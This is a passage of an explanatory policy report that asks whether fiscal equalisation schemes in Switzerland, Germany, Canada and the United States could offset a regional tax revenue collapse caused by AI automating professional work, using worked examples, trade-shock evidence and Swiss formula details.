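# Can fiscal equalisation absorb a regional revenue collapse caused by AI? Switzerland, Germany, Canada and the United States

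## What fiscal equalisation is

Fiscal equalisation moves public money towards regions that can raise little tax of their own. The usual aim is for people to get roughly the same schools, hospitals and police for roughly the same taxes, wherever in the country they live. Most rich countries do it in some form. The first distinct schemes appeared in federal countries in the 1940s and 1950s. In about 2017, the payments averaged 3.6 per cent of all government spending across sixteen economies surveyed for the OECD's *Evaluating fiscal equalisation* (2022).

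A region here means the level of government just below the national one, which is a canton in Switzerland, a Land in Germany, a province in Canada and a state in the United States. Equalisation goes with regional self-government. An older OECD paper points out that it would be unnecessary if regions had no fiscal powers.

If AI took over much of a region's professional work, such as law, finance, consulting and software, the region's tax revenue could drop fast and stay down. Nobody has yet identified a region where this has happened, so whether equalisation could absorb the drop has to be worked out from the equalisation rules, arithmetic, and the experience of regions that lost revenue for other reasons.

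### Why regions can raise different amounts

A region's tax revenue is limited by its tax base. The U.S. Treasury's *Total Taxable Resources* (2025) estimates that base for each American state. In 2023 it was $59,796 per head in Mississippi and $123,762 in New York, against a national average of $93,469. A flat 5 per cent tax on these resources would raise about $2,990 per head in Mississippi and $6,190 in New York. Mississippi would need a rate above 10 per cent to raise as much per head as New York.

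Differences like this persist. Mississippi was at 67 per cent of the national average in 2013 and 64 per cent in 2023. The United States has no formal scheme to narrow such differences (Dougherty, Montes Nebreda and Urrutia, 2025, *Intergovernmental fiscal transfers and fiscal equalization in a time of consolidation*), although large federal grants sometimes have a similar effect.

Countries that do equalise need a measure of how rich a region is. Most formulas use fiscal capacity rather than the tax a region actually collects, because a region could otherwise cut its taxes, look poor and have other regions make up the difference. Fiscal capacity is the revenue a region could raise per head if it taxed its own tax base at average rates. The Government of Canada's *Equalization Program* page describes a typical version, which applies national average rates to each province's personal incomes,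 business income, consumption and property, and treats natural resources separately. A province gains little by setting low rates, because its own rates hardly affect the calculation.

Some countries also equalise costs by paying more to regions with steep terrain, scattered villages or many old people. These payments matter less here, because a region's terrain stays the same when it loses its law firms. Other countries, including Australia and Japan, assess costs and revenue capacity together and fill the gap between them.

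### Who pays

Under horizontal equalisation, money moves by formula from some regions (payer regions) to others (recipient regions). Under vertical equalisation, the national government pays out of national taxes. Lithuania has a purely horizontal system, which is rare. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland combine the two, and most countries use only vertical equalisation.

Canada belongs to that last group, so some provinces receive equalisation payments but none make them. Ottawa makes the payments, and Albertans pay federal taxes at the same rates as other Canadians, though people in Alberta sometimes speak as if their province sent cheques to Quebec. Who makes the payments affects what happens when a rich region gets into trouble.

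### Two regions and one formula

Two invented regions, Alder and Birch, have the same number of inhabitants. Alder has a fiscal capacity of 120 per head and Birch has 80, so the average is 100. Their horizontal equalisation scheme closes 60 per cent of each region's distance from the average, a percentage called the equalisation rate. Alder is 20 above the average, so it pays 12 per head, and Birch is 20 below, so it receives 12. Alder then has 108 per head to spend and Birch has 92, which reduces the gap between them from 40 to 16. The OECD found that countries that fix an equalisation rate usually set it between 60 and 100 per cent.

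Alder then loses 20, so its capacity falls to 100. The average falls to 90 because Alder is half the country. Alder is now only 10 above the average, so it pays 6 and keeps 94. Birch receives 6 and ends up with 86.

Alder's own revenue has fallen by 20 and its spending money by 14. The formula has given back 6. The part of a lost unit of counted revenue that a region gets back, through higher receipts or lower contributions, is the replacement share, and in this case it is 30 per cent. Why not 60? Because the 60 per cent applies to Alder's fall relative to the average, and Alder pulled the average down by half of its own loss. For a formula of this simple kind:

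replacement share = equalisation rate × (1 − the region's share of national population)

A region with a twentieth of the population would get back 57 per cent under the same rules, close to the full 60. Most formulas also leave some revenue out, and a region gets nothing back for losing that revenue.

This assumes that the payment changes at once, which rarely happens in practice. Tax data take time to collect, and many countries average several years to keep payments steady. Canada's payments for 2025-26, for example, are based half on data for 2023-24 and a quarter on each of the two years before that. The measurement lag is the time between a change in the tax base and the first payment that reflects it. During this lag, Alder still pays 12 out of a capacity of 100, which leaves it with 88, less than the 92 that Birch, the poor region, still has.

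| Per head | Alder's capacity | Birch's capacity | Alder pays Birch | Alder can spend | Birch can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 120 | 80 | 12 | 108 | 92 |
| Alder loses 20, old payment still running | 100 | 80 | 12 | 88 | 92 |
| Alder loses 20, payment updated | 100 | 80 | 6 | 94 | 86 |
| Both regions lose 20, payment updated | 100 | 60 | 12 | 88 | 72 |

In the bottom row of the table, Birch also loses 20. The gap between the regions stays the same, so the payment does too, and Alder recovers none of its loss. A horizontal scheme can spread a loss only if some regions escape it. If AI destroyed professional work to the same degree in every region, the scheme would not offset any region's loss.

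Alder does even worse under a purely vertical scheme. It paid nothing under the formula before its loss, so it has no contribution to reduce, and it receives nothing until its capacity falls below the average. With Birch at 80, Alder would have to lose more than 40, a third of its capacity, before it received any payment. Alder's residents would pay less national income tax as their incomes fell, which would help them but add nothing to Alder's own budget.

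### Narrowing gaps and insuring losses

The formula in this example does two jobs, though it is easy to overlook one of them. The standing payment of 12 narrows a lasting gap between a rich region and a poor one. The fall in that payment from 12 to 6 insures Alder against part of a sudden loss.

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze, in an e-book on his country's constitutional reform published by the academic group Re-Bel (2019), distinguished "static solidarity", the level of transfers at the outset, from "dynamic solidarity", the pooling of future risks. Pure insurance in his sense ignores which region is richer. Two regions would agree on how much each expects to grow, and whichever did better than expected would compensate whichever did worse. If Alder and Birch split surprises equally and Alder comes in 20 below expectation, Birch, the poorer region at 80, pays Alder 10. That makes sense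 as insurance, but a finance minister in Birch would not want to defend it.

In practice, equalisation formulas are designed mostly to redistribute between regions rather than to insure them against shocks. Canada's constitution commits the federal government to payments that allow "reasonably comparable levels of public services at reasonably comparable levels of taxation", a commitment about gaps between provinces. Robin Boadway, a Canadian economist replying to Drèze in the Re-Bel volume, noted that public debate mostly treats equalisation as redistribution, even where people accept that it also shares risk. Canada has a separate programme, Fiscal Stabilization, for provinces whose revenue drops sharply from one year to the next, which suggests that Equalization does not adequately insure against such drops.

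The lag also makes equalisation better suited to lasting gaps than to sudden falls. Data two years old work well for a gap like Mississippi's, which has barely moved in a decade, but much less well for a state like North Dakota. According to the U.S. Treasury, taxable resources there fell from $87,582 per head in 2014 to $73,321 in 2016, after the price of oil collapsed, while the national average rose. North Dakota went from 144 per cent of the average to 115 in two years, and a formula with a two-year lag would only then have begun to reflect the fall.

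When the OECD surveyed governments in the first months of the pandemic in 2020, half expected total equalisation payments to shrink. Some, including Australia, Colombia, Finland and Poland, warned that the pandemic's regional effects might not show up in payments for several years. Such early forecasts are weak evidence of what happened afterwards, but decent evidence of how officials understood their equalisation systems.

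In theory, a country could run separate schemes for insurance and redistribution. *Federal Fiscal Constitutions* (Persson and Tabellini, 1996) models a federation of two regions in which one does well whenever the other does badly. If the law can specify a payment for every possible outcome, voters in both regions want full insurance against regional shocks and disagree only about redistribution. In practice, lawmakers cannot foresee every outcome, and constitutions usually forbid treating regions differently, so a single scheme has to do both. Voters then judge the insurance by whether the redistribution suits them. When regional governments bargain over the transfers, and each can fall back on having none, the model predicts too little insurance, because the region with the better prospects has more bargaining power and holds out for less.

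After its loss, and with the payment updated, Alder has 94. Without the scheme it would have 100. The formula reduced its fall from 20 to 14, but Alder still pays in and would be better off outside the scheme. Membership would leave it with more money only if its revenue fell below Birch's. For a rich region, equalisation is therefore like insurance that pays out only after a very large loss, and whether it is worth having depends on how likely such a loss seems. That judgement may change as AI improves.

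### Why a region cannot simply borrow

A regional government that loses revenue might borrow for a while, as households often do when they lose income. Drèze's essay describes the basic difficulty. A government can smooth a short-run shock by borrowing in bad years and repaying in good ones, but after a permanent loss there are no good years to repay from. Borrowing can still give Alder time to adjust, perhaps enough to bridge the measurement lag, but it cannot replace the lost revenue.

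The law may prevent even borrowing to cover a shortfall. For 2021 the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, counted 44 US states whose legislature had to pass a balanced budget and 35 that could not carry a deficit into the next year. These rules typically cover the operating budget and exempt capital spending, so a state can borrow to build a bridge but has to pay teachers' salaries out of current revenue.

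Until March 2025, German Länder had even less room to borrow, as they could do so only in recessions, natural disasters and other emergencies. A constitutional change that month lets the sixteen of them together borrow 0.35 per cent of national output a year, which the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, the parliament of one Land, put at about 15 billion euros. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Ausführung von Artikel 109 Absatz 3 Satz 6* (2025) would divide two thirds of this amount by each Land's tax revenue after equalisation and one third by population, using data two years old. If a Land's revenue collapsed, its share would therefore shrink two years later.

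Regions are slow to cut spending because much of it pays people they still need. *Exploring Public Employment Trends and Policy Implications in OECD and EU Countries* (2025) puts education at 34 per cent and health at 15 per cent of regional and local staff costs, on average across 32 countries. When a software firm replaces its programmers with AI, their children still go to school. Suppose half of Alder's original 108 pays for schools and hospitals, and the government protects that half. Until the payment adjusts, the loss of 20 cuts spending on everything else, such as roads, police, universities and courts, by 37 per cent. After that, the cut is still 26 per cent.

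Alder's remaining option is to raise taxes. It would have to increase its rates by a fifth to collect 120 from a base that now yields 100, and the people paying would have just lost income. Some could move to Birch, and the best paid can usually move most easily. How many would leave is disputed. *Fiscal Federalism as Risk-Sharing* (2014), a law article, cites empirical work suggesting that migration to escape state taxes may be quite limited. But that work concerns tax differences in ordinary times, and people also have other reasons to leave a region whose main industry is shrinking.

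A national government can absorb such a loss more easily than a region can. Alder's loss of 20 is a sixth of its own capacity but only a tenth of the two regions' combined capacity. A lawyer who moves from Alder to Birch leaves Alder's tax base but stays in the nation's. The US federal government has no balanced-budget rule, and the national governments of the United States, Canada and Switzerland borrow in currencies that their own central banks issue. Germany's does not, and it faces the same general borrowing ceiling, 0.35 per cent of GDP, as the Länder, though the sixteen Länder have to share theirs. Debt figures reflect this difference between national and regional governments. According to the OECD, regional and local governments account for more than 60 per cent of public spending on staff in OECD countries but owed only 19 per cent of public debt in 2021.

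The six cases below are the Swiss and German systems, Canada's two programmes, the American states after 2008, and California. This report compares them on how fast help arrives, how that help affects a region's incentives to rebuild its tax base, and whether the political bargain behind it would survive the strain.

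## How automation of professional services could cut a region's tax revenue

Suppose a law firm in Alder, the richer of the two invented regions, pays its junior lawyers 100 in salaries. Alder's government taxes that income. It also taxes what the lawyers spend on furniture and restaurant meals, and it collects property tax on homes whose prices depend partly on what lawyers can pay. If the firm starts using AI to draft contracts and cuts its junior staff, all of these receipts shrink, though at different speeds.

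Income tax revenue usually falls first, because employers deduct the tax from each pay cheque. It can fall without any dismissals if firms stop hiring or pay smaller bonuses. Most income taxes also charge higher rates on higher incomes, so a government loses more revenue from a cut in high salaries than from the same cut in modest ones. Suppose Alder takes 5 per cent of the first 50 of a salary and 15 per cent of the rest. It collects 10 from a lawyer who earns 100. If her pay falls by 30 per cent to 70, it collects 5.50, which is 45 per cent less.

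Spending falls more slowly than income, since people draw on savings and unemployment benefits for a while. When they do cut back, restaurants lay off waiters, who then pay less tax too. Property tax revenue tends to fall last, because house prices have to drop and assessors have to revalue the houses. A government may also raise its tax rate to make up for the lower values. The first year's figures may therefore understate the eventual loss of revenue.

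### When wages become profits

The salaries the firm stops paying become income for others. The partners may keep the money as profit, clients may pay lower fees, and the AI supplier will charge for its product. Alder can tax this income only if it arises there or goes to residents, and often at a lower rate than the salaries.

In this example, leaving national taxes aside, Alder takes a flat 10 per cent of wages, 5 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of local spending. The junior lawyers earn 100 and spend 60 of it locally, so Alder collects 10 in income tax and 3 in sales tax.

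Then AI replaces all of them and the 100 becomes profit. If the partners live in Alder, Alder collects 5 on the profit. Because the partners were already well off, they spend only 30 of the extra money locally, which brings in another 1.50 in tax. Alder now collects 6.50, half of what it collected before, although the region produces as much legal work and all the income has stayed there.

Alder collects less tax if outside investors own the firm, because they spend their dividends where they live. If clients drop the firm and buy their contracts from an AI company in another region or country, Alder collects nothing.

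| Where the 100 goes | Alder's tax on income | Alder's tax on spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of lawyers in Alder | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Profit, owners live in Alder | 5 | 1.50 | 6.50 |
| Profit, owners live elsewhere | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Profit of a company elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed: 50 profit to owners in Alder, 30 lower fees for clients elsewhere, 20 to an AI company elsewhere | 2.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 |

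The mixed case, in which Alder keeps a quarter of its former revenue from this work, is probably closer to what would happen. Growth could bring revenue back to 13 if 100 of wages became 200 of profit for local owners, and a firm that can draft contracts at almost no cost might well take on twice the work. But its rivals can buy the same software, and if they compete on price, much of the gain goes to clients, who may live outside Alder.

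Real tax systems share the feature that drives this example. Most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, worked out what this could mean for public budgets as AI takes over tasks. They looked at the primary deficit, which is the gap between a government's spending and its revenue before interest payments, as a share of value added, roughly the size of the economy. If public services keep a constant share of the economy and tax rates stay put, their model reduces to one line:

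rise in the deficit = (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × fall in labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of all income that goes to workers as pay. If the tax rate on labour income is 20 percentage points higher than the rate on capital income, a fall of 5 points in labour's share would raise the deficit by 1 per cent of value added.

In the economists' main scenario for the 27 EU countries, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but the deficit still widens by nearly 1 per cent of value added, almost entirely because income shifts towards capital. The size of the increase in each country depends mostly on the gap between its tax rates on labour and capital. The deficits of Slovakia and Greece widen more than three times as much as those of Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

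Tax receipts rise in this scenario, but more slowly than the economy, and people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments held public services at their old level rather than meeting this demand, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 per cent of value added, so a national government that restrained spending could improve its finances.

The outlook is less reassuring for a region. Bastani and colleagues find that when foreign investors supply the new capital, the deficit widens even if governments freeze their services. Income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax, and it also escapes the capital tax if countries tax owners where they live. For a region, investors elsewhere in the same country also count as foreign. The model also assumes full employment, and in its main version wages rise, whereas Alder's lawyers may lose their jobs or earn less.

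### Where the exposed work is

Researchers usually assess the risk by exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could do or speed up. The OECD counts a worker as highly exposed if generative AI could do or help with more than half of the tasks in their occupation. In a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2026, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues estimate that the share of such workers ranges from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent across regions. According to HRreview's *London named world's most AI-exposed jobs market*, the share is lowest in Guerrero, Mexico, and highest in Greater London, at 77 per cent. Prague and Zurich also rank high.

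Earlier automation mostly affected factory regions and places outside the big cities, but metropolitan areas and high-skilled workers are more exposed to generative AI, according to the OECD's first regional estimates (2024).

Professional work is also concentrated in metropolitan regions, especially those around capitals. Information and communication, finance, and professional and support services, which come close to the work discussed here, account for 26.6 per cent of jobs in capital-city regions, 17.8 per cent in other metropolitan regions and 12.5 per cent elsewhere (OECD, 2026). Switzerland is an exception, because its professional jobs are concentrated in Geneva and Zurich, and its capital, Bern, is relatively small.

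Jobs and income tax may be lost in different regions. Vienna's firms employ many commuters who live in the surrounding regions. In a country where income tax goes to the region of residence, the suburbs would lose income tax if AI replaced such commuters, while the city would lose business tax and the money they spend on lunch.

These exposure figures are uncertain. London's City Hall made a much lower estimate than the OECD. *Almost half of London jobs could see tasks automated by AI*, from the engineering body IET, reports that City Hall estimated that at least 46 per cent of the city's workers are in roles where generative AI could automate some tasks, compared with 38 per cent for the United Kingdom. The OECD's estimate uses ChatGPT 3.5 as the standard for what AI can do, and current models can do far more.

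For equalisation, differences in exposure between regions matter more than the overall level. On City Hall's figures, London is only about a fifth more exposed than the country as a whole. If job losses followed exposure, most of the shock would be national, and London would be hit somewhat harder. The OECD's wider range between regions leaves more room for one region to collapse while others do not, but London and Guerrero are in different countries and share no equalisation formula.

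Data on who uses AI are similarly mixed. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in January 2026 that people use Claude more in American states with more computer and mathematical professionals, but that use had become noticeably more even across the states since its previous report.

### Jobs so far

Exposure to automation does not necessarily mean job loss, and there has been little sign of widespread losses so far. The OECD counted a record 670 million people in work across its member countries in May 2026, and an unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent.

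Young people are having a harder time in the job market. Barreto and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and others (2025), who found that employment of early-career workers had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even as overall employment grew. But they also cite Hampole and others (2025), who associated AI adoption with higher productivity and more employment in highly exposed occupations. In mid-2026 the OECD judged that large language models explained little of young people's difficulties, which may owe more to a weaker labour market and longer-term changes in the skills employers want.

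London tops the OECD's ranking, so it is a natural place to look for the first effects. The Greater London Authority's *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that firms there have reported few changes in headcount, although demand may be softening for some exposed administrative and professional roles.

None of this amounts to a regional revenue loss, but the early stage of one could look the same. Junior staff earn less than senior staff and pay much less tax, so a freeze on graduate hiring barely reduces revenue at first. Over time, though, the effect grows. If 3 per cent of a firm's staff leave every year and the firm replaces none of them, it will shrink by about a quarter in ten years without dismissing anybody. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and early 2026, so it cannot settle how later, more capable models will affect employment.

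### What Chinese imports did to American public services

The best-measured precedent for job losses reducing tax revenue and then public services comes from manufacturing. Annual American imports from China rose from 26 billion dollars in 1991 to 330 billion in 2007. Some places competed directly with these imports, such as Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewellery. Others, such as Orlando, which relied on tourism, were barely affected. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) uses this difference to study what happens to local government when an area's main industry comes under pressure.

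They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. For each industry, they split the national rise in Chinese imports among the zones according to how many people in each zone worked in that industry at the outset. They then divided each zone's total by its workforce to get the rise in imports per worker. Finally, they compared how zones with high and low figures changed between 1990 and 2000 and between 2000 and 2007, allowing for differences such as education and the initial share of manufacturing.

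Imports can rise simply because Americans want more of a product, which would help the places that make it. Feler and Senses therefore predicted the growth of American imports from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, to isolate as far as possible the part that came from China's own reforms.

Their results are for an extra 1,000 dollars of Chinese imports per worker, about the difference between a fairly exposed zone and a fairly sheltered one from 2000 to 2007. All the effects are relative, so an exposed zone's revenue may have grown, but by less than it would have with less competition.

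| Link in the chain | Effect of an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median house value | −5.4% |
| Number of workplaces with 50 to 499 staff | −1.9% |
| Local governments' own revenue per head | −2.9% |
| Transfers from state and federal governments | no change on average |
| Local governments' total revenue per head | −1.9% |
| Spending per head on public welfare | −7.7% |
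| Spending per head on public housing | −6.8% |
| Spending per head on public transport | −2.4% |
| Spending per head on education | −0.9% |

The cuts came when people needed services more. Poverty rose, especially among families with children. Local governments kept spending on police and fire protection steady, but property crime still rose by 3.5 per cent. Schools had more pupils per teacher. People did not move away in noticeable numbers, so local governments had about as many residents to serve as before.

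Transfers made up about 40 per cent of local revenue, but they did not help because the formulas mostly used population and poverty rates from census years, and none took account of a locality's own revenue. A formula based on fiscal capacity would have responded, at least after a lag. The states, which paid most of the transfers, also had problems of their own. Transfers to localities fell where the rest of the state also faced heavy Chinese competition.

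Feler and Senses also estimated that a 1 per cent fall in household incomes cut local governments' own revenue by 2 per cent, partly because house values fell by 3.7 per cent and American local governments rely largely on property tax. The ratio may therefore not hold for a region that depends on income tax. It also comes from modest shocks over many years, so it may not hold for a sudden collapse.

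Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, found the original results generally robust when they built the sample in other ways. They also found that the spending cuts fell largely on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and that governments exposed to the trade shocks ran down more of their cash and financial investments. Spending on assets is easier to postpone than teachers' pay, so a government can hide a revenue loss for a few years by letting its roads deteriorate.

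Employment recovered in many of these places. Barreto and colleagues found that, from 2013 in the United States and from 2015 in Western Europe, new jobs outside manufacturing outnumbered the factory jobs lost to trade exposure. They found no such offset in Canada. The workers who lost factory jobs often did not get the new ones. Moves from manufacturing to other work accounted for less than 15 per cent of the decline in manufacturing employment, and much of the recovery came from young people starting their careers.

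A region's tax revenue might recover by itself, but twelve years, the delay after China joined the World Trade Organization, is a long time for a school budget. In Western Europe, the new jobs were mainly in producer services, the services that businesses buy, such as consulting, law and accounting. Those jobs are now exposed to AI, and a region that loses them will need to find other sources of growth.

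### Would revenue fall at all?

Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce labour tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think it may. They consider machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work, and show that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most that any labour tax could raise approaches zero as a share of output. Governments would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. Later, even consumption taxes might not be enough, because AI systems might absorb resources for purposes other than human consumption.

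That argument assumes far more automation than the loss of some legal and consulting work. Korinek and Lockwood also say the labour share may not fall, because people may still want other people to provide certain goods and services. Consumption taxes would help a region only if the people who receive the new income spend it there.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, takes the opposite view in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. It calculates how far labour's share would have to drop before American tax revenue fell, starting from a share of 57 per cent and revenue of about 4.7 trillion dollars. Ordinary growth lifts revenue to about 4.9 trillion a year later, so labour's share would have to fall to about 52 per cent within the year to cancel that gain. To keep revenue below its starting level for ten years, the share would have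 to fall to about 21 per cent. Since the 1950s it has mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent, even as computers and the Internet arrived.

ITIF assumes that income shifting from workers to owners brings in no extra tax, which is too pessimistic because governments would tax some of it. But its test is too lenient, because it requires only that revenue stay above 4.7 trillion dollars. Its figures imply that the economy grows by about 4.5 per cent a year, including inflation. If a government's revenue stayed the same in dollars for ten years, it would fall by over a third relative to the economy, and the government would struggle to pay teachers competitive salaries.

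Even if ITIF is right about the United States as a whole, a single region could still lose a large share of its wages. A one-point drop in labour's share, from 57 to 56 per cent, would remove about 1.75 per cent of all wages, which a year's growth easily covers. Spread evenly, the loss would be 1.75 per cent of wages in every region. But if half of it fell on one region that earns a twentieth of the country's wages, that region would lose 17.5 per cent of its wages. National growth would make up for this only if it happened in the same region. Half is an extreme assumption, chosen only to show how a small national change can hide a large regional one.

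A better reason to doubt a regional collapse is that professional hubs may be home to AI's winners as well as its losers. Anthropic suggested in September 2025 that AI's benefits might concentrate in already rich regions, and California's budget has gained from the AI boom. Barreto and colleagues report that regions more exposed to new digital technologies in the 2010s saw lasting employment gains, much of them in producer services. They also cite OECD research in which places with universities, large service sectors and younger populations coped better with industrial decline, a description that fits Zurich and Toronto rather well.

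But earlier digital tools mostly made skilled people more productive and replaced routine manual work. People disagree about whether AI will make lawyers more productive, as earlier software did, or replace them. The hubs that gain from AI also may not be the ones that lose revenue. An AI company's profits in San Francisco add nothing to the budget of a region whose banks have stopped hiring.

Losses might also spread across a whole country, in which case equalisation between regions would offset little. For revenue to collapse in only one region, AI would have to replace much of that region's professional work, most of the gains would have to go elsewhere, and other regions would have to avoid similar losses. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that combination today. Knowing how the existing rules would work in that case is still useful, because a region would have little time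 to change them once its revenue was falling.

### The test shock

This report compares these rules by applying the same test shock to each. A region permanently loses one tenth of its counted own tax revenue in year 0. Counted revenue is the part of a region's revenue or tax base that the equalisation formula takes into account. The region's population and tax rates do not change, and neither do other regions. A region with 1,000 of counted revenue therefore drops to 900, and the replacement share determines how much of the lost 100 it gets back.

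Losing a tenth of revenue would be a large but plausible shock. North Dakota's taxable resources per head fell by about a sixth in two years when the price of oil collapsed. At the ratio that Feler and Senses found, a 5 per cent fall in household incomes would cut a local government's own revenue by a tenth.

Suppose professional salaries, and the spending they support, bring in 30 per cent of revenue in the Alder example. If the income leaves Alder entirely, AI has to replace a third of those salaries to cause the test shock. In the mixed case, where Alder keeps a quarter of the affected revenue, the share is 44 per cent. If all the income becomes profit for local owners, it is two thirds.

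The shock is simpler than a real one would be. A real loss would probably build up over several years, giving a slow formula more time to adjust. Some professionals would move away, although the factory workers in Feler and Senses's study mostly stayed. Holding all other regions constant also makes horizontal equalisation look more effective than it would be.

The type of revenue lost also matters, and a single percentage doesn't show it. Switzerland's formula, for example, gives profits less weight than wages, so if wages in a canton turn into profits, the revenue that the formula counts could fall even if the canton's tax receipts held up.

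This report applies the test shock to four regions. Geneva is a Swiss canton with a concentration of financial firms. Hesse is the German Land that contains Frankfurt, the country's banking centre. Ontario is Canada's most populous province, and much of the country's financial industry is in its capital, Toronto. The fourth region is a high-income American state. Because the United States has no equalisation formula, and so no counted revenue, the test shock for that state is the loss of a tenth of its tax revenue.

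## Switzerland: resource equalisation among the cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons levy their own taxes on income, wealth and profits, and some have far more to tax than others. In the figures for 2026, Zug, a low-tax canton that has attracted multinational firms and wealthy residents, has more than four times the tax base per head of Jura. Resource equalisation, the largest part of the Swiss equalisation system, moves money from cantons like Zug to cantons like Jura. The national government, called the Confederation, also contributes.

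Geneva, with about half a million inhabitants, is one of the largest payers. If AI shrank its tax base, its contribution would fall too, though slowly and by much less than its revenue.

### From tax returns to an index

The *Technischer Bericht Finanzausgleich* (Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung, 2025), the federal finance administration's manual, sets out the calculation in more than a hundred numbered formulas. The first of them add up each canton's resource potential, the Swiss measure of fiscal capacity.

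Personal income is the biggest item in a canton's resource potential. The formula counts only the part of a taxpayer's income above an allowance, which was 30,800 francs in tax year 2022. A lawyer with a taxable income of 100,000 francs therefore adds 69,200 francs to her canton's potential. If her income falls to 70,000 francs, she adds 39,200, so a 30 per cent drop in her income cuts the amount counted by 43 per cent.

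Wealth counts at 1.5 per cent of its value, because cantons tax wealth far more lightly than a year's income, and company profits count at about a third. Income that employers tax at source, such as the pay of cross-border commuters, is included after some conversions, and a small adjustment covers taxes that cantons share with one another. The Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's *Finanzausgleich 2026 zwischen Bund und Kantonen* (2025) gives the results for every canton.

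| Francs per head, average of tax years 2020 to 2022 | Geneva | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income above the allowance | 29,779 | 23,657 |
| Income taxed at source | 5,495 | 1,596 |
| Wealth, at 1.5 per cent | 5,231 | 4,044 |
| Company profits, at about a third | 12,484 | 4,829 |
| Adjustment for shared taxes | 23 | 1 |
| Resource potential | 53,013 | 34,128 |

Dividing Geneva's potential per head by the Swiss average and multiplying by 100 gives its resource index, 155.3.

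Geneva taxes commuters from France and hands 3.5 per cent of their gross pay to France. The equalisation formula counts only three quarters of what Geneva keeps, because border cantons bear some costs for people who live abroad. So if a Geneva bank replaced its French commuters with software, the canton would get back less of each franc it lost than if the bank had replaced residents.

### Who pays and who receives

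Cantons with an index above 100 pay in proportion to their excess. In 2026 they paid about 19 francs per inhabitant for each point above 100. Geneva, 55 points above, paid 1,060 francs per inhabitant, or 543 million francs in total.

Cantons below 100 receive money on a progressive scale, which means that the payment grows faster than the gap. For an index between 70 and 100, the rule is:

index points received = 0.06315 × (100 − index)^1.636

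A canton with a resource index of 90 receives 2.7 points, which raises it to 92.7. A canton at 80 is twice as far below the average of 100 but receives about three times as much, 8.5 points. Cantons just below 100 receive very little. Vaud fell to 99.7 in 2026 and began receiving one franc per inhabitant.

For cantons below 70, a guarantee replaces the scale and lifts them to exactly 86.5 per cent of the average. Jura, at 64.5, received 2,207 francs a head in 2026 to reach that level. The Bundesrat, the federal government, calls the 86.5 per cent level a hard-won compromise between the cantons in its *Wirksamkeitsbericht 2020–2025 des Finanzausgleichs zwischen Bund und Kantonen* (2024), and says that no purely objective criteria could determine it. It estimates that resource equalisation reduces the differences in fiscal capacity by about a third.

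The finance administration adds up the recipient cantons' entitlements to get the scheme's total, which was 5.16 billion francs in 2026. It charges 60 per cent to the Confederation and divides the other 40 per cent among the payer cantons. The payer cantons' share cannot be lower, because the constitution requires them to pay at least two thirds as much as the Confederation.

Resource equalisation will total 5.7 billion francs in 2027. Le News, a Swiss news site, reports that about two fifths of the increase come from higher tax revenue across the country and three fifths from wider gaps between cantons. Four cantons, Jura, Valais, Uri and Solothurn, will need the guarantee, up from two in 2026. Payments for special burdens such as mountains and city centres (900 million) and temporary payments that soften earlier reforms (300 million) will bring the whole system to 6.9 billion francs, as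 Ticinonews' *Perequazione 2027* (2026) reported when the government confirmed the figures in November. Zug will pay 529 million and Geneva 497 million, net of what they receive under other headings. Rich cantons dislike the trend, and the government of Schwyz (Regierungsrat des Kantons Schwyz) has formally objected to its rising bill.

### Why a franc of profit counts for a third

Cantons collect much less tax from a franc of company profit than from a franc of personal income. If the formula ignored this, a canton with many companies would look richer than it is. The finance administration therefore multiplies profits by a factor called zeta-1:

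zeta-1 = tax collected per franc of company profit ÷ tax collected per franc of counted personal income and wealth

Both figures are national averages, so the factor is the same in every canton. It was 34.0 per cent for tax year 2020, 33.6 per cent for 2021 and 33.2 per cent for 2022. Profits from patents count at only about a third of this factor. Companies that had special tax treatment before 2020 keep some older, lower weights through tax year 2024.

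Suppose AI replaces staff at a Geneva company and 100 million francs of counted wages become 100 million francs of profit. The counted tax base falls from 100 million francs to 33 million. The standard tax rate is the average amount that cantons and their municipalities collect per franc of resource potential. At the current rate of 29.3 per cent, counted revenue falls from 29.3 million francs to 9.7 million.

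In a canton with average taxes, real revenue falls by roughly that much, and the formula works as intended. A canton that taxes profits more heavily than average loses less than the formula implies, so its contribution falls partly because of revenue it still has. A canton with very low profit taxes can lose nearly all the tax it collected on those wages while the formula still counts a third of the base.

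The legal form of the business also matters. A law firm organised as a partnership pays no profit tax, because the partners pay income tax on their shares. If they keep the money they used to spend on junior lawyers, it counts in full as personal income because they have already used up their allowances, so Geneva's contribution would stay the same or even rise.

Geneva would suffer the test shock, the loss of a tenth of counted revenue, if about 18 per cent of its counted personal income disappeared. If the lost income all became profits of companies in Geneva, 27 per cent would have to be lost to produce the same shock.

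### Four years before the first franc

Each year's payments are based on the average of the tax years four, five and six years earlier, so payments for 2026 use 2020, 2021 and 2022. Part of the delay arises because cantonal tax offices need time to assess all tax returns. The calculation then takes most of another year. For 2026, the finance administration used data available by 16 May 2025, the cantons had until the end of September to comment, and the government approved the payments in November.

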